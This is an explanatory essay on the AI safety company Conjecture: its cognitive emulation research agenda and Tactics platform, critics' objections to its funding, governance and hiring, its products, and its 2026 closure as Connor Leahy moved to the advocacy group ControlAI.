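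Omega also asked how understanding a system today would help anyone predict what it could do later. If scientists fully understood the brain of a two-year-old, they would know what the child could do now, but not necessarily what the same brain could do at thirty. A program whose parts never change avoids this problem, but most useful versions of cognitive emulation would have to learn, so they would face it.

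The commenter Wei Dai disputed the assumption that society knows how to build safe systems out of people. He pointed to companies racing to build AI, and to AI safety organisations that behave unsafely. Another reader replied that food and medicine are at least much safer than in Victorian times.

Others worried that a system with human abilities might write in seconds what takes a person hours, and that its owner could run many copies. Even if no copy were cleverer than a person, the group might plan and coordinate faster than any institution could respond. This is a serious problem for the second step of Conjecture's argument, because laws and institutions rely on people being slow and experts being scarce. Developers could also limit the speed and number of copies, but they would then lose much of the help with alignment research expected in the fourth step.

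Readers disagreed most about whether cognitive emulation was worth trying. One wrote that the plan had massively lowered their expectations of Conjecture. They thought a small organisation contributes by making parts that others can use, as Conjecture had done with interpretability and simulators. They saw cognitive emulation as cut off from everyone else's work, and thought it would matter only if Conjecture succeeded extraordinarily well. Another reader replied that hardly anyone knows how to do alignment, so a plan that is really different and not obviously bad deserves credit, and that research fields tend to neglect long shots.

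One commenter said they would have liked the project much more seven years earlier, but thought it was by then too late to build competitive AI from scratch. Someone replied that a late entrant using different technology had finished sequencing the human genome at about the same time as a project with a seven-year head start.

The case for variety in research is good, but it is weaker when the research is secret, because only the people inside a secret project learn why it failed. Conjecture's sparse autoencoder experiments gave poor results on a real language model, but other people could still repeat and improve them.

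### From cognitive emulation to "Cognitive Software"

In February 2024 Leahy wrote that Conjecture was "all in" on cognitive emulation. He said it could combine language models with ordinary software to perform basic tasks with perfect accuracy, then build harder tasks from these. Such a design needs high accuracy because errors accumulate over many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, ten steps all succeed about 90% of the time and a hundred steps only about 37%. Leahy named no tasks and gave no test results, so readers could not tell whether "perfect" meant no errors in ten attempts or in a million.

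The fullest public account came that December in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), which set out five phases, ending with cognitive emulation. Leahy and Alfour had already released early versions of what the first two phases required. Tactics was a platform for running programs that call language models. CTAC, which they called an early proof of concept, was a language for writing such programs, about halfway between ordinary code and written instructions to a model.

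The third phase, on combining many small programs, shows most clearly how Conjecture hoped to limit a system that learns. Leahy and Alfour modeled it on Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them for harder tasks. Each new ability is a piece of code that people can inspect before it runs, watch while it runs, and review in a record afterwards. This partly answers the question about the two-year-old, since everything new the system learns is written in code that people can read.

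Voyager also shows how this can go wrong. It wrote sensible programs, such as one for making a chest, but also cluttered its library with very narrow ones, including a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal ore. A library can become impossible to oversee even if each program is readable. Leahy and Alfour said the third phase had to solve this problem. They proposed stricter software engineering and better debugging tools, some of which they had built but not released.

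The fourth phase dealt with the language model itself. Conjecture wanted to teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time and check what else the model concluded from it. Ideally they would start from an "Empty Language Model", trained on patterns but not on facts. They could not afford to develop one, so they worked on fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model. They reported significant progress on this but gave no results. They wrote that the questions for the fifth phase, what human cognition is and how to achieve it, would "have to wait for another day". Fifteen months later Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing.

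In December 2024 Conjecture published tutorials on using its Tactics platform to build a simple text-based game and a clone of the game Infinite Craft. Conjecture called the platform "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" in *Tactics*, a page seeking partners. The tutorials show that people could build small applications with the platform. In these publications, Conjecture neither tried its own replacement test nor stated a limit for a system and invited others to break it.

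The roadmap described the building blocks and roughly what the experiments involved, but it did not explain how anyone would keep many fast copies within human limits, or how to predict what a language model would learn from its training. A commenter thought it risky to leave the hardest alignment problems until last. Leahy replied that he hoped to make those problems irrelevant. If engineers could not ensure that a system would behave properly, he said, they should build a different one. He now said the agenda was for staying below artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), although in February 2023 Conjecture had called the agenda a slower path to such AI.

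Leahy also addressed competition. He regarded the choice between understandable and opaque systems as political, and thought a good outcome required some way to stop reckless developers. The same reader doubted that governments could enforce such a limit when developers had so much to gain from breaking it.

Those incentives have since grown. By late 2026, agents built on end-to-end models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, without anyone writing out the steps. The readers who doubted that cognitive emulation could keep up have been right so far. But the agents' success does not test Conjecture's safety argument that nobody can say in advance what such systems will be unable to do.

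## Did the products, investors and growth serve the safety mission?

Conjecture never became the frontier AI developer that Omega feared, but there is little sign that its products paid for much alignment research. Omega was right that a small company selling AI products would come to depend on whoever had the strongest models, but was less successful in predicting how Conjecture would respond. By the end of 2024 the company was helping customers use other developers' models, and in March 2026 Leahy announced that it was closing.

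### Why Conjecture was a company

When Conjecture launched, it said that a for-profit company could raise investment quickly while keeping "as much freedom as possible to expand alignment research". A company with its own income could also more easily disagree with effective altruist donors, as Conjecture did over OpenAI and Anthropic.

Conjecture's backers included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Omega doubted that Conjecture could stay independent after taking such investors' money. Investors want results that impress them, and they usually get voting shares and often board seats.

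Conjecture also needed sales or new investors fairly soon. At $300,000 per employee, a generous estimate that Omega used elsewhere, 22 employees would cost $6.6 million a year and use up $10 million in about 18 months. At half that cost per employee, the money would last three years. Computing costs, which neither figure includes, would shorten both periods.

Conjecture's first product, released in early 2023, was Verbalize, a consumer subscription service that turned speech into text. Omega found it easy to use but no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper, though Omega knew of no detailed tests. They did not think Verbalize had succeeded commercially yet, since it was so new. They estimated that a third of Conjecture's staff, or about seven people, worked on products. Transcription has little to do with alignment, so Verbalize could serve the mission only by making money.

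### From a transcription tool to the AI race

Omega worried less about Verbalize than about what would follow it. Leahy had said that Conjecture wanted a reliable way to build and test product ideas on top of its own language models. If one of these products sold well, a competitor could copy it and improve on it by renting a stronger model from a company such as OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to train an equally strong model, which would mean joining the race, or rent one too, which would mean paying the companies already racing.

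Success could also do harm before any competitor appeared, because a profitable language-model product encourages investment in the whole industry. Omega thought this was less bad than OpenAI's approach of directly advancing the models. They acknowledged that Conjecture might have a solution, such as a product that was hard to copy or one for which its own models were good enough. They did not think Verbalize was one, because it already had several competitors, including Otter and Fireflies.

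Omega wrote that Conjecture had tried to raise a large round from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, and had turned to venture capital when the attempt largely failed. Omega thought it likely that the company might eventually get stuck on products and decide to scale up language models to get better results.

The last step of Omega's argument is the weakest. The argument shows that Conjecture would be tempted to scale, but not that it could afford to. Training a leading model costs far more than Conjecture had raised, and a company with failing products would struggle to raise the rest. Conjecture could also give up on a product, or sell to customers who cared more about reliability than raw ability.

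Omega's advice to funders could also worsen the problem they identified. If Conjecture took venture capital because safety-minded investors had turned it down, further refusals would leave it more dependent on the venture capitalists Omega worried about. Omega could reply that they wanted future effective altruist funding to depend on better governance, and that Conjecture could shrink until it needed less money. Both replies are reasonable, but a company short of cash will find them hard to act on.

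### EleutherAI and Stability AI

Omega thought the same thing had happened at EleutherAI, Leahy and Black's earlier project to build large open models so that more people could do safety research. Several people in AI safety, including Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, privately warned Leahy that an open collective would be hard to control.

EleutherAI needed a lot of computing power, and its suppliers mostly wanted capable models. Omega cited CoreWeave, a cloud computing company that supplied EleutherAI with computing power and then used its models in a paid service called GooseAI. Omega suspected that EleutherAI produced so little safety research while Leahy was there partly because it needed to please sponsors.

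Omega's more serious example was Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. As Omega understood it, the founder, Emad Mostaque, had been active in EleutherAI's online chat and recruited much of his first team there. Stability raised $100 million and presented itself as a developer of artificial general intelligence. It supplied much of EleutherAI's computing power and for a time employed some of its key staff. In February 2023 Mostaque said EleutherAI had split in two, with the capabilities people at Stability and the alignment people at Conjecture.

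This history supports a general warning about sponsors, but Conjecture was less open than EleutherAI. EleutherAI published its models and worked in public, so anyone could use the results or hire the people. Conjecture kept much of its work secret, which Omega also criticized. The harm is also uncertain. Omega acknowledged that, to their knowledge, Stability had made few algorithmic advances, and that safety researchers had made good use of EleutherAI's models. They felt more positive about Conjecture than about early EleutherAI because Conjecture focused explicitly on alignment. Still, both organizations tended to grow first, with money from people who had other goals.

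### Who controlled Conjecture?

As far as Omega knew, Conjecture's founders held most of the voting shares and venture capitalists owned about a third of the company. Omega considered this notably worse than OpenAI's structure at the time, in which a non-profit controlled a company that capped its investors' profits.

Investors with a third of the company could not outvote the founders, so an investor who disliked the safety work could not easily stop it. Omega's example of such an investor was Friedman, who had expressed scepticism about AI safety and strongly favoured open-source software, which fits badly with a policy of secrecy. Investors still had influence, because Conjecture would need money again. Founder control also meant that nobody inside the company could overrule the founders if they changed course.

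Omega proposed "springing governance" as a remedy. The founders would keep control at first, but an agreed event would transfer voting power to a board of outside advisers. The event might be the company's valuation or total investment passing a threshold, or signs that artificial general intelligence was close. Shareholders would keep their financial stakes but lose their voting power.

How well Omega's idea of handing control to the board would work depends on the event that triggers it. People can check whether investment has passed $200 million, for example, but they can argue for years about whether general intelligence is close. A financial threshold would not stop a small company from drifting slowly away from its mission. It would work better against the danger Omega had forecast, because Conjecture could not have trained leading models without raising enough money to trigger the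 handover. Conjecture's printed reply did not discuss the idea, which Omega added to the post after publishing it.

Omega also claimed investors and safety funders had heard different pitches. One experienced researcher recalled Leahy saying he would tell investors that Conjecture was very interested in making products, when its main focus was safety. Omega said several other sources had spoken to investors or to Conjecture leaders involved in the negotiations. Omega clarified that it was accusing Leahy of giving investors the impression that products came first, not of hiding the alignment work.

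Marius, the commenter who had defended Conjecture's research sprints, thought the investors understood what they were funding. Current and former staff had told him that Leahy was very direct about wanting to reduce the risk of human extinction. He added that people who invest their own money often do so partly for ideological reasons. Rohin Shah found both positions reasonable, but saw no strong reason to think Omega was wrong, since investors normally want profit.

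At least one investor understood the mission. Plural, a venture capital firm that was not on Omega's list, describes Conjecture as a startup dedicated to alignment research. In its profile of the company, Plural explains that a machine more intelligent than people might not share their preferences, and says that Ian Hogarth, the investor responsible, got involved because of alignment. This makes it hard to believe that Conjecture misled all its backers about its purpose, though an investor who understands the mission may still need the company to make money.

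### Hiring before finding a direction

Omega had a separate objection to Conjecture's growth, which would have applied even if every investor had good intentions. Startups usually stay small until they have a product that people want, because they expect to change their plans. Omega thought an alignment group should likewise stay small until it has a promising research agenda, especially because promising alignment ideas are so hard to recognise.

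Omega thought Conjecture's leaders saw the early results as good for such a young team and expected more people to be able to test more ideas. Omega disagreed with both points, and could not think of an organisation that had grown successfully by hiring first and finding out which ideas worked afterwards. They advised Conjecture to stop hiring junior staff, to choose research, products or policy as its main activity and keep the other two lean, and to consider becoming smaller. Marius objected that hiring decisions need a lot of context that outsiders don't have.

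Conjecture began in March 2022 with three founders and five employees, according to its *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), and had at least 22 staff by mid-2023. Growth had already slowed by then. Omega believed that Conjecture had not raised enough money to expand as planned. If so, the shortage had led to roughly the freeze that Omega was recommending. Leahy said in February 2024 that the company had 20 staff, and an undated listing on the jobs site Built In gives 17.

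Despite the size of its team, Conjecture dropped most of its interpretability work within about a year of starting, which is quick for any research group. But many of the people it had hired for that work left, a loss that would have been smaller at a company of eight.

### Could a product company campaign for a ban?

Conjecture's executives blamed the race on a few companies' wish to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and not on investors. They pointed out that OpenAI and DeepMind had made artificial general intelligence their stated goal. They also quoted a pitch document in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. If this is right, reforming the ownership of one small London company would do almost nothing to slow the race, and the remedy is a ban on building superintelligence. Omega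 replied that other companies' faults did not resolve their concerns about Conjecture.

The pitch document is awkward evidence for the executives' case because companies write such documents for investors. It shows an AI developer using the race to raise money, whatever its founders wanted for themselves. Ambitious founders and willing investors both contribute to the race, and Omega asked whether Conjecture's own investors would one day push the company the same way.

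Selling AI products is consistent with campaigning against superintelligence, because a ban on superintelligence would leave existing models in use, just as a speed limit leaves people free to sell cars. Conjecture's strongest defence is that it was trying to sell AI that followed instructions exactly, which Leahy argued was what businesses wanted to buy. He wrote that a cognitive emulation system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but if told to do ten simple tasks in order, it would do all ten every time. If customers pay for control, income and safety research need not compete for the same staff.

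A legal limit on the strength of models would also have helped such a company commercially. Omega had warned that rivals with better models would beat Conjecture's products, but rivals could not have kept improving their models past the limit. Working products might even have made the limit easier to pass, by showing politicians that the economy could benefit from AI without superintelligence.

Conjecture's *Our Story*, an account of the company on its website, compares this strategy to that of the Wright brothers, who first learned to control a glider while their competitors worked on engines. Conjecture wanted to build "airplanes" and saw language models as mere engines. But the comparison also supports Omega's critique. Wilbur Wright expected that once an aircraft could be controlled, others would quickly solve the motor problem. Similarly, a better method of controlling language models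 could make it more profitable to build stronger ones, unless a ban came first.

Conjecture's business did not noticeably make its leaders less outspoken. In March 2023, Leahy signed the open letter calling for a pause, and that autumn he worked with ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, to press governments to halt the development of artificial general intelligence. In their December 2024 roadmap, which also set out Conjecture's product plans, Leahy and Alfour attacked technology companies for helping to defeat SB 1047, a Californian bill that they described as making developers liable when AI caused more than $500 million of damage. They also called Anthropic reckless for releasing an AI agent that could operate a user's computer.

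### What became of the products

In his February 2024 review of Conjecture's first two years, Leahy did not mention Verbalize. By then the company was selling cognitive emulation to businesses, and he reported work with its first enterprise customers. He did not name them or say what they paid. An applications team turned the research into tools, which Conjecture offered to install and adapt for each business.

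The Tactics platform, new in late 2024, brought Conjecture's products and research closer together than Verbalize had, because it was also the first stage of the company's safety plan. This partly answered Omega's complaint that a small company was doing too many separate things. Conjecture promoted Tactics with tutorials for simple games and advertised for partners, offering them custom systems and access for their own programmers. Successful companies advertise too, so this is weak evidence about sales, but nothing Conjecture announced suggests a product that could support twenty people.

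The first half of Omega's forecast, that Conjecture would get stuck on products, was probably right. The second half also looks right at first sight, because Conjecture evidently did some work on its own models. *Our Story* describes staff building "our suite of state of the art LLMs" with cognitive emulation on top, and adds that the company makes the necessary engines. Leahy's two-year review lists state-of-the-art language models among the company's achievements, along with having run and broken supercomputers.

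However, neither text gives a model's size, cost or test results, and companies use the phrase "state of the art" freely. The roadmap is more specific and suggests something much more modest. Leahy and Alfour, who could not afford to develop the new kind of model they wanted, designed Tactics so that users could switch between different providers' models. They also expected to cover a growing range of tasks by combining many small programs built on existing models, without needing increasingly powerful ones.

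Conjecture had therefore ended up with the other option Omega described. It did not try to outbuild OpenAI or Anthropic, but its customers needed models from companies like them, so every successful program on Tactics would have earned those companies some money, though surely a tiny amount compared with their other revenue. This was much less harmful than joining the race Conjecture wanted to stop, but it meant that Conjecture's business worked better as its opponents' models improved.

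### The closure

In March 2026, four years after Conjecture started, Leahy announced that the project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised. He is now its US executive director. ControlAI wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI, and its *Superintelligent AI* presents this as the way to prevent human extinction. Conjecture's executives had argued to Omega for the same ban in 2023.

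Leahy could have campaigned for a ban without running a product company, but Conjecture probably made people more willing to listen to him. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* introduces him as the founder of EleutherAI and Conjecture, and reports that he has briefed the governments of countries including the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Omega had worried that such outreach would damage officials' goodwill towards AI safety. It became Leahy's main job, at an organisation with no AI product to sell.
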